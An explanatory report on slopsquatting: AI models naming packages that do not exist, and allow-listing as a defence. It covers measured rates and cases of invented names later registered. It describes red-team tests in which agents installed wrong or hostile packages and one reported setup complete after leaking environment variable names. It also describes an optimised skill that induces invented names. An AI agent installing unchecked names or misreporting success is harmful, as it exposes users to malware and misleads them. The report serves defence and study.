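# Allow-listing packages, skills and web addresses that AI models name before agents install or use them

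## Names, registries and approved lists

Most software contains a good deal of code that its developers did not write. Programmers publish reusable code in bundles called packages, and others install them by name from a registry, a public or private service that maps names to downloadable resources. The two largest public registries are PyPI, the Python Package Index, and npm, which serves JavaScript. A program called a package manager fetches the packages. Python programmers use `pip`, and JavaScript programmers use a tool also called `npm`.

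AI agents now do some of this installing. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and ordinary software carries them out. The model supplies the name of the thing to install, and sometimes the name is wrong. If nothing has that name, an outsider can register it and supply code to everyone who installs it afterwards. The name may also belong to something real that the user did not want. One defence is allow-listing, in which an organisation keeps a list of the resources its agents may use, and its systems refuse everything else or send it to a person for review. The problem and the defence also extend to code repositories, agent skills (bundles of written instructions that an agent loads to learn a task), tool servers and web addresses, but packages are the older and better-studied case.

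### From a request to running code

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to add PDF export to a web application. The model chooses a library and writes `pip install` followed by a package name. Unless the agent has looked the name up, it is only text, with no link to an actual package. The agent's software then passes the command to the operating system, which runs it with the user's permissions.

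Next, pip resolves the name. It fetches the registry's entry for that name, picks a version (normally the newest one that fits), reads the metadata to see which other packages it needs, and repeats the process for each of those, so a single name can bring in many packages. Zimmermann and colleagues, cited in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026), found that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Then pip downloads the files, builds them if they came as source code, and copies the result into place. Finally, the application imports the package, loading its code so it can be used.

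The package's own code can run at several of these points. *The stages of package installation* (Nesbitt, 2026) splits installation into six stages, of which only the last two, the build and the install hooks, should run anything the package supplies. Install hooks, or install scripts, are small programs that the publisher includes and the package manager starts automatically. npm's are called `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`. In August 2025 a malicious `postinstall` script in a compromised release of Nx, a JavaScript build tool, stole developers' credentials and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories.

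Real package managers don't follow the six stages neatly. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Unfinished Work in Package Security* that pip may have to run a package's build code to read its metadata, with the full permissions of whoever typed the command. So if a check waits for pip to work out the list of dependencies, hostile code may already have run.

npm has narrowed this opening. Since version 12, which came out in July 2026, it no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Attackers like install scripts because they are fast: the malware does not have to wait for somebody to use the package, as GitHub explains in a review of recent attacks. But an agent often imports a package moments after installing it, to see whether it works. Bagmar and Saraf planted a test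 package whose code ran on import. The agent installed it from an untrusted server and imported it as a check, whereupon the package sent the names of the machine's environment variables (settings that often hold passwords and keys) to the researchers' endpoint. The agent reported that setup was complete.

People used to check what they were installing mostly in the second or two between reading the command and pressing Enter, when they might notice an odd name or an unfamiliar server. Bagmar and Saraf argue that this incidental pause has kept unchecked installation survivable. An agent can now go from the request to the import without that pause. Of the four agent programs they tested, Claude Code shows the user each command for approval, while Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor's command-line agent ran commands at once under the settings used in the tests. None of the four automatically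 checked names, versions or sources before installing.

People often install packages under the wrong name. A placeholder package called `sklearn` gets about 1.7 million downloads a month from developers who mean `scikit-learn`. Models often notice wrong names, but sometimes too late. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of model and agent program on projects whose documentation contained wrong package names. In 91 of 1,080 runs, the agent ran the install command with the wrong name. In 68 of those 91, it flagged the problem after running the command, when an attacker's code could already have run.

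### What a name points to

The holder of a registry name decides what it points to. In the terms used by PyPI's *Common questions*, the name belongs to a project, a project has releases (its versions), and a release has one or more files, which pip downloads. Someone who types `pip install requests` has chosen only the project. The package manager chooses the release and file, and whoever controls the project that day decides what the files contain.

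A user can register an unclaimed name on PyPI with a verified email address and two-factor authentication, though PyPI now rejects addresses that a reputation check identifies as disposable. Users don't have to show that they are a company or that they have any connection to the name. In June 2025, one spam campaign created 207 accounts in four hours and later published more than 1,500 empty projects, according to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025).

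PyPI rejects project names that clash with a module in Python's standard library, look confusingly like an existing project's name, or are on its administrators' banned list. That list includes `requirements.txt`, because people who mean to type `pip install -r requirements.txt` often leave out the `-r`. The similarity rule may already block some of the names in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`. They counted a run as compromised if the agent tried to install the wrong name, whether or not an attacker could have registered it. When an owner deletes a project, PyPI lets any other user register its name.

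PyPI does not review first-time uploads before the public can install them. It gets 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies on outside researchers and users to report malware after publication, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Its newer upload checks concern file formats. Since July 2026, npm has automatically scanned new packages before releasing them, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). The scan typically takes about five minutes, and npm may hold a suspicious package for manual review or block it. Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which states that neither registry reviews first-time uploads, is therefore out of date on npm. Scanning makes crude malware harder to publish, but a package with no detectable malicious code still gets through, regardless of who published it or what they named it.

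### Typosquatting, dependency confusion and slopsquatting

Attackers have exploited this openness since long before language models wrote code. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a slight misspelling of a popular name and waits for someone to type it by mistake. Bagmar and Saraf estimate that `tdqm`, a live package whose name swaps two letters of the progress-bar library `tqdm`, appears in more than 960 public lists of project requirements.

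In a dependency confusion attack, an attacker publishes a public package under the same name as a company's internal one, and the package manager installs the wrong one even though the name is correct. With pip, this happens when a command adds a second registry through the option `--extra-index-url`, because pip searches both registries and installs the package with the higher version number. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios, the fake package was instead on the added server, which offered version 99.0.0 of `pytest`, a common testing tool. That version number was higher than the genuine package's on PyPI, so the fake took precedence.

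Slopsquatting is the variant that depends on language models. A model produces a name that belongs to no existing resource, and somebody registers it so that people or agents who follow the model's output receive the registrant's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The attacker asks a model coding questions, collects the names that do not exist, registers some of them and waits for other users to ask something similar. Churilov put the cost of a large sweep at about $1,160 in model fees, with registration free.

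The differences affect which defences work. npm says it can detect and block typosquats but cannot detect dependency confusion, because a public registry has no record of companies' private package names. An invented name may not resemble any existing package, so a similarity filter may miss it.

### Existence, identity and safety

Discussions of this problem tend to conflate three questions about a name: whether it exists in the registry, whether it refers to the resource the user needed, and whether that resource's content is safe.

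An existence check is a single query to the registry. If the name isn't registered, the agent can stop before anyone has had a chance to claim it. Finding that the name is registered is much less useful. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, call it a dangerous misconception that comparing a model's output with a list of existing packages can fully prevent these attacks, because an invented name joins the list once an attacker registers it. They describe this as a weakness of "whitelisting", but the check they describe is against everything in the registry. An approved list that somebody has chosen package by package does not fail in the same way.

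Checking that a package is the one the user meant is harder, because the registry has no record of the user's intent. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a project whose error message recommended installing `data-utils`, an unrelated package on PyPI. Detecting the mistake requires comparing the package with evidence from outside the registry, such as the project's own list of dependencies. Every agent refused the suggestion in every run.

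A package can be unsafe even when its name is real and is the one the user wanted. In an attack that PyPI described in April 2026, intruders used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used library for calling language models. Anyone who installed the latest version during the hours they were available got malware that harvested their credentials.

Bagmar and Saraf use slightly different categories. They require that a package come from a trusted registry (authentic), that its name match what the developer needs (intended), and that its version have no known unpatched vulnerability (safe). The first two properties are both part of identity as defined here. The third is narrower than safety, since malware that nobody has discovered yet would satisfy it. They do not address existence, because their threat model starts from names and servers that the attacker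 already controls.

### Allow-lists and deny-lists

An allow-list, or approved list, is a set of entries and a rule that refuses any request that matches none of them. A package entry can have up to five fields. The last is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, which changes if the file changes.

| Field | Example | What can get through if the entry leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
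| Kind of resource | Python package | A repository or skill with the same name |
| Registry | PyPI | A package with the same name from another server |
| Name | `requests` | Anything in that registry |
| Version | 2.10 | A later release, including one by an intruder |
| Hash | The file's SHA-256 value | An altered copy, for instance from a mirror |

A request passes only if it matches every filled-in field of at least one entry. The software can compare the first four fields before it downloads anything. It can check the hash only after the file has downloaded, and must do so before any build step or script runs.

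A deny-list does the opposite, blocking known bad resources and letting everything else through. PyPI's quarantine works this way for the whole registry, making a reported project impossible to install until an administrator has reviewed it. The weakness is that malware stays available until somebody installs or scans the package, recognises the malware and reports it, and somebody else acts on the report. LiteLLM was first reported 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined at 2 hours and 32 minutes, even though it had 15 to 20 million installs a week and many people could have noticed. Quarantine took 3 hours and 42 minutes for `telnyx`, which was hit by the same wave of attacks.

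Suppose an attacker registers a package at 10:00 under a name that a model invented, and an agent tries to install it at 11:00. Even at LiteLLM's pace, a deny-list would not include the package until after 12:30, so the install would go through. An allow-list would block the package because it isn't listed, without anyone needing to know anything about it. The one-hour gap is realistic, since in May 2026 an Nx contributor installed a malicious dependency 77 minutes after it was published.

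A minimum age for releases can cover part of the same gap without any list. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that by September 2026 npm, Yarn, Bundler and several other package managers had added cooldowns, which refuse releases younger than a set number of days. The Nx project had configured a seven-day cooldown, but the contributor's package manager was too old to support the setting and skipped it.

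npm's rule for install scripts is a small allow-list that many JavaScript developers already use. A project records in its `package.json` file which dependencies may run scripts, and npm skips the scripts of any dependency without an entry, as npm documents. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) advises developers to review the pending scripts, approve the ones they trust and commit the resulting list along with their code. The list covers running scripts only. A package without an entry still installs, and its code still runs when something imports it.

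An allow-list also blocks good packages that nobody has reviewed yet, and listing a package does not make it safe. An entry for "LiteLLM, from PyPI" that left the version open would have let the malicious releases through. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs left the version open in this way and fetched the latest one. An entry that specified an earlier version and its hash would have blocked the malicious releases.

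## How often models name packages that do not exist

About one in every 20 to 28 packages that recent models name does not exist, according to Churilov's tests of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. For some models from two years earlier, the rate was more than one in four. Published rates range from under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent, and much of that spread comes from differences in the requests researchers used and how they counted names.

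### From a prompt to a rate

To measure how often models name packages that do not exist, researchers give a model thousands of coding requests, extract the package names from its answers and check whether each package exists. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, built a set of requests that later studies have reused. About half came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They took the 20 most upvoted questions under each of 240 topic tags, once for 2023 and once for all earlier years. For the rest, they had a language model write coding requests based on the descriptions of popular packages, one for each description.

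Extracting package names from the models' output is the hard part. An install command such as `pip install flask` names the package, but only 7 per cent of the outputs that Spracklen and colleagues collected contained one. Import statements don't always identify the package, because they name modules, the units of code inside a package, and a module's name can differ from its package's. For example, Python code loads the image library OpenCV with `import cv2`, but the package's name on PyPI is `opencv-python`. Spracklen and colleagues therefore ignored imports. They read the install commands and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original request. Churilov parsed the imports and used a table of about 1,157 common import names to match modules to packages.

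The lookup can also go wrong. Spracklen and colleagues compared the names with complete lists of PyPI and npm from 10 January 2024. Churilov queried the live registries and counted a name as missing only if two separate lookup methods both failed to find it in two checks at least 12 hours apart. These checks took place in November 2026, but the models had answered in April, so Churilov also counted a name as invented if its package was created after the answer.

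There are several ways to turn the counts into a rate. Suppose a model responds to five requests:

| Response | Packages named | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 (a refusal) | 0 | 0 |

The mention-level rate is the invented share of all package references. Here it is 5 per cent, because one of the 20 names is invented. The response-level rate is the share of responses that contain an invented name. Here it is 20 per cent, because one of the five responses does. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) defines a third rate, the average of each response's own share of invented names. Here it is 10 per cent, because half the names in response 3 are invented and the other four responses contain none.

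If the model then answers 45 more requests without naming any packages, the mention-level rate stays at 5 per cent but the response-level rate drops to 2 per cent. Churilov's data look more like this case. The counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 imply about 30,000 package references in 39,969 responses, or fewer than one per response, and its response-level rate is lower than its mention-level rate.

### The 2024 baseline

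Spracklen and colleagues presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, but the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. They ran 16 models on Python and 14 of those on JavaScript, collecting 576,000 code samples. The models named packages 2.23 million times. Of those references, 440,445 (19.7 per cent) matched nothing in the registry. These unmatched references contained 205,474 distinct names.

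The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, averaged 5.2 per cent. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 21.7 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.59 per cent on Python and 4.00 per cent on JavaScript. CodeLlama 7B had the highest, 26.12 per cent on Python and 35.71 per cent on JavaScript.

An attacker needs invented names that recur, so Spracklen and colleagues also tested repetition. They took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times on four of the models. The same name came back all ten times in 43 per cent of cases and never came back in 39 per cent. Only 18 per cent fell in between, so an attacker can quickly tell which names are worth registering. The 43 per cent may overstate how often names recur in everyday use. In the main tests, the models answered the package questions at a temperature of 0.01, which removes nearly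 all randomness from their output. If the repetition test used the same setting, that would explain some of the repetition.

The overall rates are probably somewhat too high as well. Djire and colleagues point out that registry lists leave out a language's standard library, the modules that come with the language, such as Python's `os` and `json`. If a model lists `json` as a requirement, the lookup fails even though the module exists. In their tests of eight small open models, this mistake raised the Python rates by as much as 9.4 percentage points. Spracklen and colleagues may have encouraged such answers by telling the model, in one of their questions, to begin its reply with a package name whether or not the task needed a package.

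*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) used the response-level rate, the share of responses that name at least one invented package, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the 19.7 per cent. The study gave 11 models coding tasks in Python, JavaScript and Rust, and repeated each request five times. The rates ranged from 0.22 per cent, for an Nvidia version of Llama 3.1 on JavaScript and Rust, to 46.15 per cent, for IBM's Granite 3.0 on Python. GPT-4o, the only closed model tested, had a rate of 3.52 per cent on Python and 10.99 per cent on Rust. The study also used a broader definition of an invented package, which included real packages registered after the model's training data ended, because the model could not have learned their names.

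### Five models from 2026

Churilov ran the prompts from Spracklen and colleagues on five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. The figures below come from version 4 of the paper, published in November 2026. A refusal is any response in which the model declined or gave no usable code.

| Model | Invented share of package references | Python only | JavaScript only | Responses with an invented name | Refusals |
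|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per reference and the lowest per response. It gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts, and a response without code cannot contain an invented package. Choosing a model by the per-response rate alone would therefore favor models that refuse more often.

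The five models name nonexistent packages at similar rates, about the same as the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, has about the same rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas in 2024 the average rate for open models was four times that for commercial models. Churilov concludes that the gap between leading open and commercial models has closed, but does not determine whether smaller open models have improved.

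In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found higher rates on JavaScript than on Python, and higher rates on Stack Overflow questions than on machine-written requests in 29 of their 30 tests. In 2026, Churilov found the opposite of both for every model. The models may have changed, but the method changed too, because Churilov read package names from import statements. Krishna and colleagues did the same and had already found higher rates on Python with models from 2024, averaging about 23 per cent on Python and 15 per cent on JavaScript across 11 models. Churilov removed the best-known mismatches between module and package names and still found higher rates on Python, though rarer mismatches remain in the count. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 is therefore rough, even though the prompts are the same.

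All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 of them for PyPI and 16 for npm. Those names make up less than 5 per cent of the 2,282 distinct names in the data, but they account for about 42 per cent of invented references. An attacker who registers one of them could reach users of every model in the test. Spracklen and colleagues found less overlap in 2024, when 81 per cent of distinct invented names each came from only one model.

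Outsiders cannot register some of the 104 names. Four begin with `@ember/`, an npm prefix (a scope) that only its owner can publish under. PyPI's list of banned names and its similarity rule block others. Churilov also found that outsiders had registered only about 1 per cent of all the invented names within six months.

### Superseded figures

Versions 1 to 3 of Churilov's paper gave higher numbers, which still circulate. 張 (2026), in *幽靈依賴* ("Ghost Dependencies"), a Taiwanese news article published the month before version 4, gives rates of 4.62 to 6.10 per cent, 127 names shared by all five models and 53 that attackers could still register. Version 4 replaces the rates and the count of shared names, and withdraws the count of names that attackers could still register.

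The largest error in the earlier versions was treating the module name in an import statement as a package name, so they could count correct code as an invention. They also checked names against lists from 2025, which lacked packages registered between then and April 2026. Churilov also removed names that no registry would accept, such as those containing spaces. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count of invented references fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 references removed, 189 were import names, 51 were packages that already existed and 44 were names that no registry would accept. Rates fell by about a fifth for every model.

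The count of 127 shared names was wrong even by the old method, because the stored data contained 139. Of the 121 PyPI names among them, 26 came only from correct import statements. The 53 registrable names consisted of 41 that PyPI's security team had left open to outsiders and 12 that the security company Socket had judged registrable on npm. PyPI did not identify the 41, and the list has since changed, so Churilov gives no new figure.

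*From Guesswork to Grounded*, by the software company Sonatype, reports that 27.76 per cent of 36,870 recommendations for upgrading a package pointed to a version that does not exist. This figure is easily confused with the rates for invented packages, but the packages here were real. Compare the Cloud reported a rate of about one in 16 for newer models. An invented version number normally just makes the installation fail, since only the package's owner can publish new versions.

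### Where the names come from

Spracklen and colleagues called the precise causes an open question, though their data rule out some possibilities. Nobody has directly tested most of the explanations offered since then.

Spracklen and colleagues tested four models with ten settings that restrict a model to its most likely next tokens (the word fragments that it writes one at a time), and the rate of invented names rose slightly. So invented names are apparently often the model's most likely output rather than random slips. Very random settings do add further errors, and GPT-3.5's rate reached 31.8 per cent at its maximum temperature.

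Only 0.17 per cent of the invented Python names matched packages that had been deleted from PyPI, so memory of deleted packages explains very few of them. Confusion between languages explains more, since 8.7 per cent were the names of real packages on npm, the JavaScript registry.

Most of the names were not misspellings either. Only 13.4 per cent were within two character edits of a real package, and nearly half were six or more edits away. By contrast, 54 of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models produced are a single edit from a registered name. But PyPI now has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so a short, plausible name has a good chance of being close to a registered one anyway.

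Churilov proposes two reasons why models from different companies invent the same names. One is that the companies train their models on much of the same public text, including tutorials and forum posts that refer to a package by its module name or a nickname. A model that has seen `import cv2` in thousands of programs may then write `pip install cv2`. That install command is wrong even though the import is correct, so Churilov kept any name that appeared in even one install command on the list of suspect names.

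Models also extend naming conventions too far. Ember, a JavaScript framework, has modules with names like `@ember/service` that all come inside its main package. Models treat them as separate packages and try to install them. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to set up OpenTelemetry, a monitoring toolkit, it loaded a non-existent package, `@opentelemetry/auto`, alongside the real `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. Churilov suggests that this problem is worse in Python because its package names are less regular, with a mix of underscores, dots, dashes and single words.

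Krishna and colleagues suggest a different reason for the gap between languages: a guessed name is more likely to match a real package when more names are registered. When they counted, npm had 3.4 million packages, PyPI about 605,000 and the Rust registry about 170,000. If they are right, JavaScript's low rate is less reassuring, because a guess that matches an unrelated package counts as correct in all these studies.

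Krishna and colleagues found lower rates of invented package names in models with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Models built for coding did worse than general-purpose ones, averaging 30 per cent against 15 per cent on Python. Larger models do not always do better, since Claude Haiku 4.5 outperformed the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Churilov first attributed this to a reasoning setting, but then found that neither model had been using it, and now has no explanation.

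### How instructions change the rate

A model's instructions can affect how often it invents packages far more than the choice among Churilov's five models does. In *Harmless Yet Harmful*, Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with an ordinary Python skill from a public marketplace. A program repeatedly rewrote the skill, keeping the versions that made the model invent the most packages. The final skill contained no package names or malicious requests, only encouragement to be imaginative and complete.

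The open coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B named at least one nonexistent package in 3.53 per cent of its responses with the original skill and in 57.76 per cent with the rewritten skill. The rewritten skill also raised GPT-5's rate from 1.28 to 29.29 per cent, even though the search had never used GPT-5. Llama 3.1 8B's rate hardly changed, rising from 16.43 to 17.74 per cent.

Hsu and colleagues then tested the kinds of instruction separately on the Qwen model:

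| Instructions in the skill | Responses with an invented package |
|---|---|
| Original skill | 3.53% |
| Be thorough | 3.57% |
| Look for further possibilities | 17.21% |
| Be creative | 44.60% |
| Be creative and thorough | 55.96% |

Asking for thoroughness alone made no real difference, but it added about 11 points when the skill also asked for creativity, perhaps because a model keeps naming packages after it has run out of real ones.

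These numbers come from text that a program optimised for this purpose, so a developer who tells an agent to be creative should not expect them. Hsu and colleagues report that adding a phrase like "use as much imagination as possible" to the end of a skill had only a limited effect. They also had a language model rewrite the skill to look natural to a reviewer. Versions that used one kind of instruction stayed below 4 per cent, and the full version reached 8.26 per cent.

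The main risk is therefore a deliberately tuned skill, which is hard to spot. Of the six scanning tools the researchers tried, only Snyk Agent Scan flagged the optimised skills. When they added that scanner to the search, the program found versions that evaded it and still raised the rate of invented names. The optimised skill also made the model repeat the same invented names more often. Distinct names fell from 73.7 to 54.4 per cent of all invented names, so an attacker has fewer to register.

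Rates rise further when the request contains a false name. Krishna and colleagues call this induced hallucination, and found it nearly twice as common as the natural kind, though from far fewer prompts. Djire and colleagues put made-up package names into their prompts and saw rates rise by up to 45 percentage points. On Ruby, rates reached 80.9 to 95.2 per cent. Even the five largest of the 17 models benchmarked in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) failed 85 per cent of the prompts about plausible but non-existent npm and Rust packages. Prompts can also invite a guess without naming a package, like the requests in *Names Can Hurt* (2026) for "the newest and most capable library" for a task.

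These figures measure how easily a model accepts a false premise, so they are weak evidence of how often it invents names unprompted. They matter for agents because an agent can pick up a wrong name from a project's documentation, as in Bagmar and Saraf's tests.

### Gaps in the measurements

Churilov's rates may be too low. Spracklen and colleagues published their prompts in January 2025, so the 2026 models may have trained on them, and Churilov did not run new prompts for comparison. The extraction also misses some names because it reads only the first package in each `pip install` command and skips other installation tools such as Poetry and uv.

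Refusals could bias the measured rates in either direction. If GPT-5.4-mini tended to refuse requests that call for obscure packages, its rate of naming nonexistent packages on the remaining requests would look too low. Churilov ran that model at its lowest reasoning setting to save money and did not test whether more reasoning would change the rate. The DeepSeek result is also somewhat uncertain, because the service's records during the run showed a different model name from the one Churilov had requested.

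The results do not carry over to mid-tier models. Churilov expects that smaller Qwen and Mistral models and older Llama models, which many organisations still run, may be as unreliable as the models of 2024. There do not yet appear to be comparable measurements of the models released in autumn 2026. The newest model Churilov tested dates from March.

The largest gap in these measurements is that the models all answered from memory, while a coding agent can often search the web or query a registry first. Churilov notes that such lookups could eliminate invented names, but did not test this. An agent with a search tool may not use it, so *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), a study of invented repository names, recorded how often agents searched as well as how often they got the name wrong. For packages, a rate of 4 or 5 per cent describes what a model writes when nothing checks it, and the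 share that agents go on to install could be much lower.

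## What happens when someone registers an invented name

Anyone can register many invented names for free, and researchers have done so several times to see who would install the packages. One harmless package drew more than 30,000 downloads in three months, while another drew one to four a day. Outsiders seem to register such names much less often than alarmed accounts suggest. Of the 2,282 names invented in April 2026 by the five models Churilov tested, 25 had been registered by November, and at least one of those contained malware.

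### Costs and returns

An attacker first has to find names worth registering. The sweep that Churilov priced at about $1,160 covered nearly 200,000 responses and turned up 2,282 distinct names, or about 50 cents a name. A narrower search, the 39,969 requests to DeepSeek V3.2, cost $11.11 and returned 1,251 invented references, or less than a cent each. Writing the prompts cost nothing, because Spracklen and colleagues had already published them.

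The return is harder to estimate. It depends on how many people make a request that could trigger the name, how often the model then writes it, how often somebody installs the package, and how long the registry takes to remove it. Good measurements exist only for how often the model writes the name.

Most invented names come up rarely. In Churilov's data, the 104 names that all five models invented appeared 2,699 times, or about 26 times each on average. The other 2,178 names averaged fewer than two appearances each. If models handled a million requests a day with the same mix of topics as Churilov's prompts, the average name in the first group would appear about 130 times a day, and the average name outside it about eight times. Real requests probably cluster around popular tools more than the test prompts do, so a few names would appear much more often than these averages. An attacker can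 look for those names with little effort by repeating prompts, as Spracklen and colleagues did.

Many of those appearances would not lead to an installation. Some would be import statements, which download nothing. If Python cannot find the module, the program stops with an error, and the agent may then try to install a package of the same name or look up the right one.

The package also has to stay in the registry. A package that a handful of people install each week could last much longer than the malicious LiteLLM releases did, because fewer people would notice a problem. Attackers can also get past automated scanners. Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?* describes packages that contain no malicious code themselves but list a dependency by web address, which npm allows, so the package manager fetches the harmful code from the attacker's server during installation.

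### Two harmless test packages

In early 2024, Bar Lanyado of the security company Lasso noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, offers a command-line tool, but users install it with `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Nobody had registered the name `huggingface-cli`, so Lanyado uploaded an empty package under it. By Durnas's account, the package received more than 30,000 authentic downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public repositories.

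The test showed that a package with an invented name can be downloaded many times without any promotion by the person who registers it. It shows less clearly how many people an attacker would have reached. Automated systems often download the same package each time they build a project, so 30,000 downloads may represent far fewer users. Some of those users may also have followed Alibaba's instructions without asking a model anything. The models that Lanyado tested are also now several generations old.

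Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found the second package name, `react-codeshift`, while searching public code for `npx` commands that named packages nobody had published. `npx` is a JavaScript tool that downloads a package and runs it in one step. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) reports that the name appeared in more than 200 GitHub repositories. The number had reached 237 by 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name with an empty package.

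Eriksen traced all of them to a single change to a repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 agent skills that a language model had written, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills contained instructions to run `npx react-codeshift` to modernise old code written with React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

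The mistake then spread as people copied the file. About 100 forks (copies of a repository that other users make) kept it in its original location. One user put it in more than 30 repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. Another person replaced `npx` with the equivalent command `bunx` but kept the wrong package name. The command could only fail until Eriksen registered the name, which suggests that few of these people had tried it.

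After the registration, npm recorded about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five. According to Eriksen, such packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from security scanners and servers that mirror the registry, and none after that. Eriksen therefore attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but a download count does not identify who or what made the request, so the later downloads could also have come from people who copied the command by hand.

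Even if agents made all the later downloads, 237 repositories led to only two or three installations a day, compared with more than 300 a day for `huggingface-cli`. None of the 237 was a major project. The number of repositories that mention a name is therefore a poor guide to how many victims an attacker could expect.

The case matters more for how the name spread. After a model invented it once, other agents could read it in a file as an instruction. An attacker could have found the name as Eriksen did, by searching GitHub, without paying for any model responses. Once the attacker had registered it, no model would have needed to invent it again.

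### How often outsiders register invented names

The best data on registrations come from an accidental leak. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent PyPI's security team and Socket the list of names that all five models had invented. The next day, Churilov mistakenly published the list in the study's public code repository and in an open archive. It stayed there until 7 November, and someone else's copy from July is still online. Earlier versions of the paper had also included some of the names.

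The mistake made it possible to test whether publishing invented names attracts squatters. If it does, outsiders should have registered the published names more often than similar names that stayed private. Churilov compared the 104 shared names, which had been published, with 128 private names that exactly four of the five models had invented, and wrote down the analysis plan before checking the registries. The main test used only groups of names that were similar in length and frequency, which left 87 published and 101 private names.

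Outsiders had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 private ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 6.9 percentage points fewer registrations among published names to 2.5 points more, so publication probably did not cause a rush to register them. But the study could have missed a modest effect. Churilov calculates that groups of this size would reliably show an effect only if publication raised the share of registered names from 1 per cent to about 10.5 per cent.

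There are other reasons not to read much into the zero. PyPI's rules barred outsiders from registering many of the names on the list. Few people may have seen the list, since the archive had only 20 downloads. Attackers also have little need for someone else's list when they can generate a new one for a few dollars.

Overall, outsiders registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1 per cent) within about six months, 22 on PyPI and three on npm. One of the 25 was among the 104 published names, but it was outside the groups in the main test. The other 24 were among the 2,178 private names. Half of those 24 were registered within 89 days, the earliest after 13 days and the latest after 153.

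| What outsiders registered | Names |
|---|---|
| Packages with files that Churilov did not inspect | 22 |
| A malicious npm package, which npm later replaced with a placeholder | 1 |
| An empty package whose publisher said it reserved the name | 1 |
| A package containing only a description file and no code | 1 |

Some of the 22 uninspected packages could be malicious, but many may have nothing to do with slopsquatting. At its usual pace, PyPI gained well over 100,000 projects during the period. Models tend to invent sensible-sounding names, and a developer may choose the same name for a new project without having seen a model suggest it. Researchers and security teams also reserve names to keep attackers from using them.

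The count could also miss attacks. It covers only names that models gave in response to one set of prompts, and an attacker who asked about other subjects would collect other names. A PyPI package that its owner published and then deleted before November might have left no trace.

The public malware record for the npm package dates from after Churilov's April tests, so somebody registered the name after the models had invented it. This sequence is consistent with slopsquatting, but it does not prove that the attacker got the name from a model. Churilov's data also do not show how many people installed the package.

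### Names that once carried malware

The five models also suggested the names of at least 23 malicious packages that the registries had already removed, 13 from npm and 10 from PyPI. These names are not strictly invented, because packages once existed under them.

Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting, a description that fits the PyPI names better than the npm ones. When npm removes a malicious package, it can put its own placeholder under the name, and it had done so for all thirteen npm names. Socket reviewed a name held this way on Churilov's earlier list and judged that attackers could not exploit it. Another 15 npm names belonged to packages that their publishers or npm had withdrawn, and two of those also had malware records.

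The 23 are not necessarily past slopsquatting attacks, because the attackers may have been counting on human errors, which often produce the same names. Durnas gives the example of `unused-imports`, a malicious npm package. Developers normally install `eslint-plugin-unused-imports` to find unused import statements in JavaScript code, and either a model or a person in a hurry could shorten that name. `unused-imports` was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, and npm has since placed it under a security hold. Durnas suspects slopsquatting but acknowledges that Aikido cannot prove what the attacker intended.

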